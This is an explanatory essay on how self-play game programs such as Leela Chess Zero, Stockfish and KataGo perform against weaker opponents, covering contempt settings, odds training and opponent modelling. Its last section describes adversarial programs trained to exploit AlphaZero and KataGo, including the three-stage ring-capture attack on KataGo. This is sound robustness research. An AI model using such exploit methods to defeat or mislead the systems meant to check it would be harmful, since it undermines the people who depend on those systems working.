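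Chess and Go are much easier for neural networks to learn than Nim. In Nim, the result depends on parity, meaning whether certain counts are odd or even, and changing a single heap can reverse it. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no clue about who is winning. Part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, and similar positions often have similar results. A network can therefore learn a lot about an unfamiliar chess position from familiar ones, so Nim is a poor guide to how badly a chess program will play after an unusual mistake.

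Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time and parity no longer mattered. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds. In the other, lookup tables replaced the networks in five-heap Nim. A table can store the right answer for any position without learning a rule. It chose moves about twice as accurately as the network, but still reached only about 80% accuracy, and it improved as it visited more positions. A table learns nothing about positions it hasn't visited, so missing experience probably accounts for some of its remaining errors, even though it doesn't need to learn parity.

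Parity comes up in chess endgames, where having to move can be a disadvantage. *Impartial Games* constructed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, and Leela Chess Zero's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%. But searching only three positions was enough to find the winning move.

### Chess endgames

Chess is a more relevant test because endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play from every position with only a few pieces left. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with these tablebases in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The positions included many that sensible play would never reach.

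They tested one network from very early in training, with a self-play rating of 1717, and a much later one rated 3062. Their nine sets together contain about 20.7 million positions, on which the networks made the following numbers of mistakes.

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Later | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Accuracy rose greatly with training, even in positions that the program would seldom have met in self-play. With search, the later of the two networks made about one mistake in 29,000 positions. This is good evidence that a lack of experience with such positions does little harm in simple chess endgames, though comparing two checkpoints can't rule out a temporary drop in accuracy between them.

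Rarity still seemed to matter for the network alone. In queen-against-rook endgames, only 3.4% of positions were draws, and the later network made mistakes in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also found more errors at distances from checkmate that are rare in the tablebase. But they measured rarity in the tablebase rather than in Leela's training games, so the link to training experience is indirect.

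Search didn't always help. In one position, the network's top choice was a winning pawn move, but a search of 1,600 simulations switched to a king move that only drew, and it returned to the winning move after about 2,700. In another, the network's top choice was a drawing move, and the search also chose a drawing move until about 12,000 simulations. Positions with more pieces can be even harder. *Impartial Games* describes one from a game between Leela and the engine Stockfish 12 in which Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves, even after examining more than a million positions.

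### A fall in accuracy during training

Neumann and Gros did find accuracy falling during self-play training in Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. They were studying how a network's size affects its strength. Their earlier paper, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of network size in Connect Four, Oware and Pentago, another game of making lines on a board. In the later study, ratings in Oware and checkers rose with size up to a point and then fell, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the largest networks had not reached perfect play.

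Neumann and Gros trace the problem to how often positions occur. In all four games they studied, position frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the nth most common position occurs in proportion to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions are openings. In Oware and checkers, captures empty the board, so many games pass through the same few endings, which also become very common. Larger Oware networks predicted the results of endings better than smaller ones but were worse at openings. The improvement on endings mattered less than the loss on openings because a search can usually solve endings anyway.

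Showing that a network got worse during training requires measuring it over time, not just comparing it with networks of other sizes. Neumann and Gros also did this for the largest Oware network. Its error on early-game positions fell, levelled off, then rose towards the end of training, while its error on late-game positions kept falling.

They suggest that this happens because the results of openings depend heavily on the players' skill, so the network has to keep revising what it has learned about them as it improves. A position just before the end has much the same result whoever is playing. Earlier research found that changing targets can leave parts of a network inactive, which would make it harder to relearn the openings. This remains a hypothesis, and removing late-game positions from the training data did not eliminate the inverse scaling.

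The loss of accuracy in Oware affected common openings that strong opponents also reach. The analysis left out positions that occurred only once in training, which made up most of the positions the agents encountered. The effects of an unusual mistake would be most likely to appear in those positions.

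## Why play aimed at a perfect opponent draws with a weak one

A program can keep every skill it has learned, judge every position correctly and still take fewer points from weak opponents than it could. In self-play, it learns to value a move by what happens next against an opponent as good as itself. A trap that only a weak player would fall into adds nothing to a move's learned value, because the self-play opponent avoids it.

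In a drawn chess position, a program might have one move that trades most of the pieces, leaving about ten moves to play, and another that keeps them on the board for about 40. If neither side can force a win after either move, both have a minimax value of 0.5, so a program that chose only by minimax value would have no basis for preferring one. But if a weak opponent has a 5% chance of making a losing mistake on each move, and the program always wins after such a mistake, the program scores about 0.70 on average in the short game and 0.94 in the long one.

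The search in AlphaZero-style programs moves towards minimax values, though it doesn't calculate them exactly. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) explain in *BRExIt* how this happens in expert iteration, the general method behind such programs. The search starts from the replies that the program's own network suggests, and with more simulations it approaches the best reply to a perfectly rational opponent.

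*Search-contempt* reports that when Leela Chess Zero played 100 games against itself with the usual search and little randomness, about 20 games were drawn for every one that had a winner. Both sides tended to exchange pieces quickly and reach a drawn endgame. These games were between equals, so they don't show how often the program would do the same against a weak player.

### A move that stops being worth playing

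Programs can even learn to prefer a move that is worse against weak players. Suppose a program often reaches a position with two reasonable moves. Move A always leads to a draw, so it scores 0.50 against anyone. Move B leads to a complicated game, scoring 0.49 against a strong opponent and 0.65 against a weak one.

Early in training, the program's self-play opponent is weak and B averages 0.65, so the program learns to play B. Later, the opponent is strong and B averages 0.49, so the program switches to A. The switch raises its score against strong opponents by 0.01, or about 7 Elo points, and lowers its score against weak ones by 0.15, or more than 100 Elo points.

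This decline involves no forgetting. The network's forecast for B falls from +0.30 to −0.02 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, and both forecasts are correct for the opponent the program had at the time.

The example shows only that a decline is possible. In it, only the choice of move changes, whereas a real program also gets better at playing the complicated positions after B. Few moves guarantee a draw against a weak player, who usually has many later chances to make mistakes, and a stronger program exploits more of those mistakes. The overall score falls only if the loss from safer moves outweighs these gains.

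The right move also depends on how often the program will meet weak opponents. If a share q of its opponents are strong, B averages

0.49q + 0.65(1 − q) = 0.65 − 0.16q

which is more than 0.50 unless q is above 15/16. A program with one weak opponent in every ten games should therefore still choose B. In late self-play, q is effectively 1, so the training favours A.

### Contests with weak entrants

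Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, because the equilibrium player picks each option at random and so averages 0.50 against everyone. This is a disadvantage in contests where programs play many rounds against one another. Suppose five of a program's nine opponents follow predictable patterns. A program that detects patterns might score 0.90 against each of those five and 0.45 against each of the other four, for an average of 0.70. The equilibrium player still averages 0.50 and finishes well behind, even though no opponent can beat it in the long run.

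An equilibrium player does better in poker, where many mistakes cost money against any sensible opponent. Folding an unbeatable hand, for example, gives up the pot whatever the opponent's strategy. But an equilibrium player still wins less from weak opponents than a program that adapts to their faults.

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, a series of tournaments between poker programs, used two rules for choosing a winner. Under one rule, the program that won the most money in total was the winner. The other rule eliminated the program with the lowest total, recalculated the totals without it, and repeated this until one program was left. The invented results below, in chips per 100 hands, show how the two rules can produce different winners.

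| | against equilibrium player | against exploiter | against weak player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | – | +10 | +50 | +60 |
| Exploiter | −10 | – | +200 | +190 |
| Weak player | −50 | −200 | – | −250 |

The exploiter wins the most money. Under the elimination rule, the weak player goes out first, so the exploiter's 200 chips no longer count and the equilibrium player wins. Which program is better depends on whether results against weak players matter.

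### Contempt in chess engines

Chess programmers have long used a setting called contempt to keep engines from accepting draws against weak opponents. The simplest version counts a draw as slightly less than half a point. For example, move A might lead to a certain draw, while move B leads to 30% wins, 38% draws and 32% losses against a strong opponent. With draws counted as 0.50, A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.49, so the engine chooses A. Counting draws as 0.45 lowers A to 0.45 but B only to about 0.47, so the engine chooses B.

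The Stockfish developer lucasart (2014), in *Dev Builds » 20140714-2314*, measured the effect of setting contempt to a fifth of a pawn against Stockfish 3, an older version more than 180 Elo points weaker. Each row of the table covers 40,000 games.

| Version | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing version | 21,843 | 15,616 | 2,541 | 0.741 |
| With contempt of 20 | 22,721 | 14,420 | 2,859 | 0.748 |

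The engine drew 1,196 fewer games, won 878 more and lost 318 more. This raised its rating against the weaker engine by 6.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.9. In another 40,000 games, this time in self-play, the setting made no measurable difference, so a developer who tested only in self-play would have seen no benefit from it.

A later version of contempt had a larger effect. Nicolet (2017) reported in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625* that Stockfish's lead over Stockfish 7 grew from 121 to 154 Elo points with a contempt of 40, equivalent to a rise in score from about 0.67 to 0.71. But Nicolet (2018) reported in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* that when the developers looked for a default value, 20 passed a test for loss of strength against the current version and 25 failed. So the contempt of 40 that helped most against a weaker engine was too high against an equal one.

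Stockfish's evaluation at the time came from rules that people had designed and tuned, so an engine can draw too often with weaker opponents without self-play training. Searching for the best move against strong replies is enough. Nicolet (2021) explains in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* that when Stockfish moved to a neural evaluation, its developers could not get contempt to work with it and removed the option.

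A forum discussion, *Contempt and the ELO model*, points out that Elo ratings can't represent a setting like contempt, which helps against weaker opponents and hurts against stronger ones. Raising a player's rating raises its expected score against everyone. The rating of an engine with contempt therefore depends on how many weak opponents it plays. When Stockfish's developers turned contempt on by default in version 9, they expected a larger gain in rating lists based on games between different engines than the 45 points they had seen in self-play.

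### How Leela Chess Zero adjusts for a weaker opponent

Leela Chess Zero's (Lc0's) network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Version 0.30 added a form of contempt that adjusts these estimates for the difference in rating between the two players. The search then uses the adjusted estimates to choose a move.

A simplified calculation shows why adjusting for a weaker opponent favours complicated positions. Suppose the adjustment doubles the odds of winning and halves the odds of losing, with draws making up the rest.

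| Move | Estimates against an equal (win / draw / loss) | Score | Adjusted estimates | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (quiet) | 5% / 90% / 5% | 0.50 | 10% / 88% / 3% | 0.53 |
| B (complicated) | 30% / 38% / 32% | 0.49 | 46% / 35% / 19% | 0.64 |

The adjustment raises B's value much more than A's, because a difference in skill has more effect when either side could easily win. Lc0's actual method also accounts for how accurately both players are likely to play. The same rating gap has less effect between two very strong players than between two weaker ones.

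The method doesn't change the network's move probabilities, so the search still starts with moves suited to an equal opponent. The Lc0 project recommends examining at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect. The engine finds tactics as well as before because the method changes how it values results, not how deeply it searches.

The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of the rating gap. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* describes an error in the first version, whose Elo model came from matches between very strong engines. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, users had to enter ratings of 2750 and 2550. If they entered the true ratings, the engine overestimated the gap and took more risks than they intended. The Lc0 project warns that the moves the engine suggests at extreme settings may not be sound at the highest level.

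### Playing without a queen or a knight

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. A perfect opponent would win, so a search that approaches perfect play has little basis for choosing between moves that all lose. To have a chance, the engine must find moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has written about Leela's odds games, observes that playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even by sacrificing more pawns.

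*Search-contempt* varied only the amount of search and measured Leela's results against a fixed opponent when Leela started without its queen.

| Positions examined per move | Games won with the usual search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search, examining 25 times as many positions reduced the share of games won by about ten percentage points. *Search-contempt* attributes this to deeper search finding better replies for the opponent, including ones the real opponent would miss. This shows that finding better moves against perfect play can produce worse results against a weaker player. The table counts only wins, so some of the games no longer won may have been draws.

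The new method, search-contempt, stops the imagined opponent from improving. On the opponent's turns, the search runs normally for a set number of visits. After that, it keeps choosing replies in the same proportions as it has so far, even if one of them turns out to be a blunder. The engine's own moves still get the full search.

Suppose a move sets a trap in which the opponent's obvious reply loses, but a less obvious one leaves the engine with an expected score of only 0.20. The usual search eventually settles on the second reply and values the trap at 0.20. If the first few visits favoured the obvious reply 60% of the time, search-contempt values it at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.68. Against an opponent who finds the right reply, the engine gets only 0.20. *Search-contempt* acknowledges that assuming a weaker opponent can lead to objectively bad moves, and that the weaker the assumed opponent,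 the worse the engine plays in ordinary self-play.

The first public odds program, which Lc0 (2023) released for games without a knight, used contempt and assumed ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for its opponent. With more pieces missing, contempt alone worked badly. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network evaluated some positions as though missing bishops were still on the board. Its ordinary self-play games always started with all the pieces, so it had trouble with unfamiliar positions in addition to the problem of assuming a strong opponent.

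The developers then trained a network on games in which Leela with contempt played without a knight against an actual weaker player, an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The network could learn directly from these games which positions were difficult for such an opponent. Playing without a knight, it won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. In three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters, another engine, Komodo Dragon, won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10, though it faced different players.

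In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project's members say the specially trained networks are much stronger at odds than Leela with contempt alone. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 fast games with an extra knight. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, then scored 12.5% in 16 games.

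Even these bots accept some draws. In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and participants found that it usually let them draw by repeating moves when it was far behind. Avoiding the draw would often have meant losing. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the challenge by 20 points to 14, while most other grandmasters and masters scored well below half.

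This kind of training has a drawback if the opponent turns out to be strong. In the odds network's training games, White was always the stronger player. Lc0 therefore had to swap the colours in the network's input when Leela played as Black, or the network would have treated the human as the stronger side. For the same reason, the network probably overestimates White's chances when the players are equal.

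In Go, the weaker player can receive a handicap by placing extra stones at the start. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes a version of KataGo's network that a contributor fine-tuned for an extreme handicap. Black starts with 17 to 20 stones and tries to hold the entire board, while White tries to keep a single group alive anywhere. As in odds chess, training from the handicap position gives the network experience of starting far behind, which it doesn't get in games from an empty board. But if both sides in those training games are equally strong, White still gets no practice against a weaker player's mistakes.

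### Learning how an opponent plays

Contempt and odds training both require someone to decide in advance how weak the opponent is. A program can also model the opponent from its moves and adjust its play accordingly. This can work better than using a rating because two players of the same strength may make different mistakes, but a wrong model can badly hurt the program's results.

Suppose a player's model of its rock-paper-scissors opponent predicts rock every time. Always playing paper scores 1 if the model is right and 0 if the opponent plays scissors instead. A more cautious player chooses paper with probability x and otherwise plays at random. It scores 0.5 + 0.5x against rock and 0.5 − 0.5x against scissors, so raising x increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally. With x = 0.2, the scores are 0.60 and 0.40.

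One method used in poker, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows a model of its play with probability p and otherwise plays to do the most damage. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), for some values of p the resulting strategy is much less exploitable than a pure best response to the model and wins only slightly less from the modelled opponent. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) compared several methods against opponents who make mistakes but choose better moves more often than worse ones. A restricted method of this kind was significantly less exploitable than the other methods that used an opponent model, but more exploitable than an equilibrium strategy.

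Hernandez and colleagues use opponent models within AlphaZero-style training. On the opponent's turns, their search starts with move probabilities from a model of the actual opponent instead of the program's own network, but it can depart from the model if it finds a better reply. They chose this over fixing the opponent's moves to match the model because a strategy that relies completely on an imperfect model can fail badly. In Connect Four, programs trained this way did better against fixed opponents than programs trained by ordinary expert iteration.

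A player can also limit its risk to what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes methods by Ganzfried and Sandholm in which the player keeps a running total of "gifts", the expected winnings an opponent gives up through mistakes against an equilibrium strategy. The player can risk up to that total on exploiting the opponent and still get at least the value of the game in expectation. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this as a safety allowance that depends on the match so far and a model of the opponent.

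Adding a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, a pass that loses to the other three, shows how the total works. If the equilibrium player's opponent passes once, the player scores 1, which is 0.5 more than the value of the game, so it has received a gift of 0.5. It can now risk playing paper in the next round because it expects rock. Even if the opponent plays scissors and wins, the player has scored 1 point over two rounds, which is what perfect play guarantees.

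Without the option to pass, the opponent can't give gifts, because rock, paper and scissors all do equally well against the equilibrium player. This holds even if the opponent plays rock every time. To exploit that habit, the player has to play paper more often, which risks a score below 0.5 if the opponent switches to scissors.

Within a single game of chess, a program could safely exploit a weak opponent if it had proof that several moves all led to a draw with perfect play. It could then choose the one that the opponent was most likely to answer wrongly, without giving up the draw. Tablebases provide that proof in simple endgames. Earlier in the game, the program has only estimates, so a move that looks like a harmless attempt to win may lose to a strong opponent.

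## Leela Chess Zero's results against weaker engines

In 2018, Leela Chess Zero could almost match the best conventional engines, but it scored surprisingly few points against weaker ones. *CCCC stage 2 ended. Leela 4th with a good performance!* (2018), a post on the project's blog, acknowledges the problem after an eight-engine tournament on Chess.com. Leela finished fourth, one point behind the conventional engine Komodo. Against the top two, Stockfish and Houdini, Leela scored 9 points out of 20 and Komodo 7.5. Against the bottom four, Leela scored 23 out of 40 and Komodo 26.5. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, so a larger test was needed.

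### Laskos's test

In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines* (2018), a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Kai Laskos matched a single Leela network against four groups of three conventional engines. The first two groups each contained Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo, with the versions in one group about five years older than those in the other. The remaining two groups contained weaker engines. Leela ran on an ordinary graphics card, with one minute per game plus one second per move. It played each engine 24 times, once with each colour from 12 opening positions, for a total of 72 games per group. The engines' ratings came from a published rating list based on fast games between engines.

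Leela's score of 41.7% against the strongest group corresponds to a rating of 3322, 58 points below the group's average. The last column of the table shows the score the Elo formula predicts for a player with that rating.

| Average rating of group | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3380 | 6 | 48 | 18 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3069 | 22 | 42 | 8 | 59.7% | 81% |
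| 2855 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 70.8% | 94% |
| 2274 | 61 | 11 | 0 | 92.4% | 99.8% |

Leela scored higher against each weaker group and lost no games to the weakest, but it scored far less than its rating predicted. Its results against the other three groups, taken separately, would give it ratings of 3137, 3009 and about 2707. Laskos put the difference between the first two ratings at 185 points, with a margin of error of 69, so the small number of games can't explain the difference.

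Leela dropped 21 points against the 2855 group, while the formula predicts about five. Draws accounted for 15 of those points and losses for six. Even if Leela had won all six lost games, it would have scored only 79%.

Laskos tested one network at one time, so his results don't show a decline. Tournament results suggest that Leela had been improving against weak engines. In April 2018, an early network lost 25 games, drew two and won one by forfeit in the fourth division of Season 12 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), according to the Leela Chess Zero project's record. Another network won the same division the following season with 22 points out of 28. Some of that gain came from hardware, because Leela had no graphics card in the first event and two in the second.

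### A blunder rate or a flatter curve

Branko Radovanović, another participant in the 2018 discussion, suggested imagining an engine that crashes at random in 20% of its games. It can never score more than 80%, however weak its opponent. It also loses more rating points to crashes against weak opponents than against strong ones. Crashes would reduce an expected score of 50% to 40%, a drop of 70 Elo points, and an expected score of 99% to about 79%, a drop of more than 550 points. Severe blunders would have the same effect if almost any opponent could punish them.

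Christopher Whittington had noticed a similar pattern in the Chess.com tournament. Leela lost one game to each of its five highest-placed opponents, none to the sixth, and two to the engine that finished last. Other engines mostly lost more often to strong opponents than to weak ones.

After testing the first two groups, Laskos estimated that Leela played at least as well as the latest Stockfish in 60% of its games and made a severe blunder in the other 40%, costing it half a point or a full point. If that rate were the same against every opponent, Leela could score at most 80%, even if every blunder cost only half a point. It scored 92.4% against the weakest group, so the rate can't have been constant. Laskos had already said that it should fall against much weaker engines, because they would miss many of the tactics needed to punish Leela. The drop in losses from 18 to zero fits this explanation,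 but the blunder rate can predict Leela's scores only if one knows how it varies with the opponent.

Laskos's second model replaces the 400 in the Elo formula with 1000:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/1000))

This gives a flatter curve, meaning that the score changes less as the rating difference d grows. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.72 instead of 0.91. To find Leela's rating on this curve, one solves the formula for d and adds it to the group's average:

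- The 3380 group gives 3380 − 146 = 3234.
- The 3069 group gives 3069 + 171 = 3240.
- The 2855 group gives 2855 + 385 = 3240.

Laskos's post gives these ratings as 3335, 3339 and 3340, about 100 points higher than his scores imply. This is probably an arithmetic error, and it doesn't affect the main result that a single rating fits all three groups.

He chose the number 1000 to fit those three groups, so their agreement doesn't test the model. The fourth group does, because he predicted Leela's result before he had it. He expected Leela to perform 380 ordinary Elo points above that group, which fits a rating near 3240 but not one near 3340. It performed 433 points above, with a margin of error of 138. A rating of 3238 on the flatter curve predicts a score of 90.2%. Leela scored 92.4%, a difference of less than two game points over the 72 games.

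*Schizophrenic rating model for Leela* (Laskos, 2019) proposed a third model after a later network had played 1,000 very fast games against each of seven engines. The model treats Leela as a mixture of two players, one rated 3500 with a weight of 53% and the other rated 2430 with a weight of 47%. Unlike the crash model, it sets no fixed cap on Leela's score, because even the weaker player beats a sufficiently weak engine.

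The mixture scores 50% against an engine rated 3071, so by that measure it is also rated 3071. An ordinary player with that rating would score about 98% against a 2400 engine, but the mixture scores only 78%. Laskos concluded that Leela's place in a rating list depended heavily on which opponents the list included. The model fitted all seven results closely, but he didn't know whether Leela was weak in some games and strong in others, or switched between the two from move to move.

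### Why Leela dropped points

One explanation is that Leela evaluated positions well but calculated poorly. Laskos tested the 2019 network on two sets of 200 positions, allowing one to two seconds per position. The first set contained opening positions that mostly require general judgement. Over five runs of this set, Leela found the answer in 761 of 1,000 attempts, while the best conventional engine found it in 558. On the second set, which was tactical, Leela found 150 answers, while the conventional engines found between 195 and 199.

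Leela's search examines far fewer positions than a conventional engine's. In a discussion on the project's forum, *Leela performance so far in the Champions Bonus* (Saharaiar, 2019), a participant gave typical speeds in that year's TCEC of about 57,000 positions per second for Leela and 70 million for Stockfish. If Leela's network gives a low probability to the reply that refutes a move, Leela may play the move before its search has examined that reply closely.

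In April 2018, an early Leela network played a match against the grandmaster Andrew Tang, who scored only 4 points out of 44. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that in Tang's one win, Leela lost its queen to a simple tactic after searching for less than a tenth of a second. The network had given the losing move a probability of 90% and Tang's reply 10%. Lichess estimated that Leela would have avoided the blunder if it had searched for a quarter of a second.

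A weak search can also make an engine that didn't learn by self-play score more evenly against weaker and stronger opponents than their ratings predict. Later in *Schizophrenic rating model for Leela*, Blass (2019) asked whether Stockfish would behave like Leela with a hundredth of the usual time. Laskos tested this on Stockfish 10, giving it 0.01 seconds per move and its opponents one second. It scored 45.7% against an old version of the engine Ethereal and 8.9% against a newer one. These scores imply a gap of 374 ± 53 Elo points between the two versions, compared with 495 on the rating list.

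The effect in the Stockfish experiment was much milder than Leela's. In Laskos's 2018 test of Leela, the first two groups of opponents were 311 points apart on the rating list, but Leela's scores against them implied a gap of only 126. Still, the Stockfish experiment shows that the balance between evaluation and search can cause some flattening, whatever the training method.

Another explanation is that Leela often failed to win endgames where it was ahead. The Leela Chess Zero project listed such failures against Stockfish and Komodo as well as against Crafty and Pedone, which didn't reach the second stage of the Chess.com tournament. The organizers didn't let Leela use endgame tablebases, and the project estimated that it would have won at least three more games with them.

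Drawing winning positions loses Leela more points against weak opponents because it gets such positions more often. Suppose it draws a quarter of the games in which it gets a winning position. It would lose 2.5 points per 100 games this way against a strong engine if it got one in 20% of games, and about 11 against a weak engine if it got one in 90%. But very weak engines defend badly in endgames, which would help explain why the draws almost disappeared against Laskos's fourth group. Laskos didn't analyse how the draws in his test came about.

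Self-play may have contributed to the endgame problem. According to the project's post, Leela often missed perpetual checks, in which one side forces a draw by repeatedly checking the king. In training, Leela chose some moves at random to explore, and a random move can interrupt the series of checks. Perpetual checks were therefore rare in its training games, and the network had few chances to learn them. In one tournament game, Leela rated a position as overwhelmingly in its favour because it had a pawn close to promotion, and detected only later that its opponent could force a draw by perpetual check.

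Training against equals can lead an engine to enter simple positions more readily, which might also explain Leela's draws. Leela drew 51 of its 70 games in the second stage of the Chess.com tournament, more than any other engine. But the draws alone don't show whether it chose quiet positions or failed to win good ones.

Unfamiliar openings are a less convincing explanation for Laskos's results. *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines* (2018) reports that Leela did about 100 Elo points worse than conventional engines from odd starting positions, which a participant attributed to a lack of training on them. But Laskos used the same openings against all four groups, so a general weakness in them would also have lowered Leela's score against the strongest engines. Leela's hardware is a less convincing explanation for the same reason, although a faster graphics card might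 have reduced the shortfall by letting Leela find more tactics.

The test did not include a conventional engine of Leela's strength playing the same four groups. Laskos reported that conventional engines generally follow the Elo formula closely, but he based this on rating lists rather than a matched experiment. A comparison with a neural network trained only on other engines' games would show more about the effect of self-play. Srdja Matovic suggested such a comparison in the 2019 discussion, on the theory that Leela's network still contained traces of its early, weak play. Without that comparison, the results show that Leela had a shortfall but not how much of it came from self-play.

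### Later networks

Leela has changed a great deal since 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project switched to transformers, the type of network used in language models, in 2022. Nobody appears to have repeated Laskos's test with these newer networks, so it is unclear whether the shortfall remains. SPCC's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* covers many of them, with 1,000 games each, but only against Stockfish.

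Leela users were still arguing about its results against weaker opponents in 2019. After 31 rounds of a TCEC bonus event that June, Leela's performance was about 130 Elo points below expectation. It had lost only one more game than it had won against the top four versions of Stockfish, so most of the shortfall came from games against lower-placed engines. But the field contained many Stockfish versions, and some users pointed out that Stockfish's developers had built each new version to beat the older ones. Others blamed the prescribed openings, which in some games covered at least the first 15 moves by each side. One user denied there was a problem, because Leela had drawn a smaller share of its games than any other successful engine in an earlier knockout event.

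Results from early 2021 suggest that Leela's curve had become steeper since 2018. On a private rating list by SCCT, a Leela network scored 78.2% against a mixed field in which Stockfish scored 81.5%. If Leela's curve had been as flat as in 2018, it would have needed a rating about 555 points above its average opponent to score 78.2%. That rating would have been roughly 290 points above Stockfish's, and Leela's expected score against Stockfish would have been about 66%. In the TCEC Season 20 final, a Leela network scored only 47% against a Stockfish version from the same month. The calculation is rough because the networks, hardware and openings differed, and the average opponent's rating has to be estimated from Leela's own.

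Leela's result in the premier division the same season is further evidence against a large shortfall. Before the final, Leela finished ahead of Stockfish in the division, where both played six other engines. If Leela had still been losing many points to weaker engines, it would probably have done worse there than in the final.

More recent results point the other way. *Season 28 premier division final results* (2025) counts game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening with each colour. Leela and Stockfish each won one of their four pairs against each other. Against the other six engines, Stockfish won 18 of 24 pairs and Leela won 12, and each lost one pair. In the next season's premier division, Leela scored 50% against Stockfish (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026) but finished third, behind Stockfish and a newer engine, Reckless.

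Four pairs or eight games are too few to show that Leela was as strong as Stockfish. Stockfish had won the Season 26 final by 57 points to 43, and a stronger engine should also win more often against the rest of the field. The prescribed openings also make the scores harder to interpret. *TCEC S29 division P started* reports that White won every decisive game in the Season 29 premier division. When an opening favours White that much, a strong engine may win with White and lose with Black against a weaker one, so the pair ends level.

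Settings can also cause poor results against weak engines, even when the network hasn't changed. Chessdom reports that in a Season 24 event, an error in Leela's contempt setting made it sacrifice material for nothing against Cheese and Drofa. The error didn't affect its play against strong engines. Leela had lost no games against the weakest of Laskos's groups, which included an older version of Cheese.

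## Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers trained a program specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, and it beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs. Its wins show that KataGo has a weakness, but it is harder to tell whether that weakness grew as KataGo improved.

### Training an opponent to find a weakness

Timbers and colleagues froze their own copy of AlphaZero and trained a second program to beat it at Go. The second program learned not to pass until the board was almost full. AlphaZero predicted a win until the end, then passed in a position that was a loss under the scoring rules. Human players would have removed the stones that could not avoid capture and given AlphaZero the win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* cites win rates for the second program of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move.

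*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* used a similar method on KataGo. The researchers kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained only its adversary, changing the usual self-play loop in two ways. First, the adversary learned only from positions where it was its own turn, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Second, when the adversary's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it predicted the reply by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights.

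An untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong KataGo and learn very little. The researchers therefore started it against an early checkpoint that played without search. Whenever it won more than half of its games, they moved it to a later checkpoint. After the latest checkpoint, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. As in the AlphaZero case, human players would probably have given KataGo the win, but KataGo had trained on the scoring rules that the researchers used. The adversary's much smaller network accurately predicted the results of these games, so the positions are not too hard for a neural network to learn.

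This attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 simulations per move. The researchers also blocked it completely with a hand-written rule against passing too early. They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. This adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo did, with 14% as much computing power, and found a more serious weakness.

### How the attack works on the board

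In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture, and they usually leave dead groups alone because capturing them would waste moves.

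The second adversary's attack has three stages:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. It plays badly on the rest of the board, so KataGo builds up a large lead.
3. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

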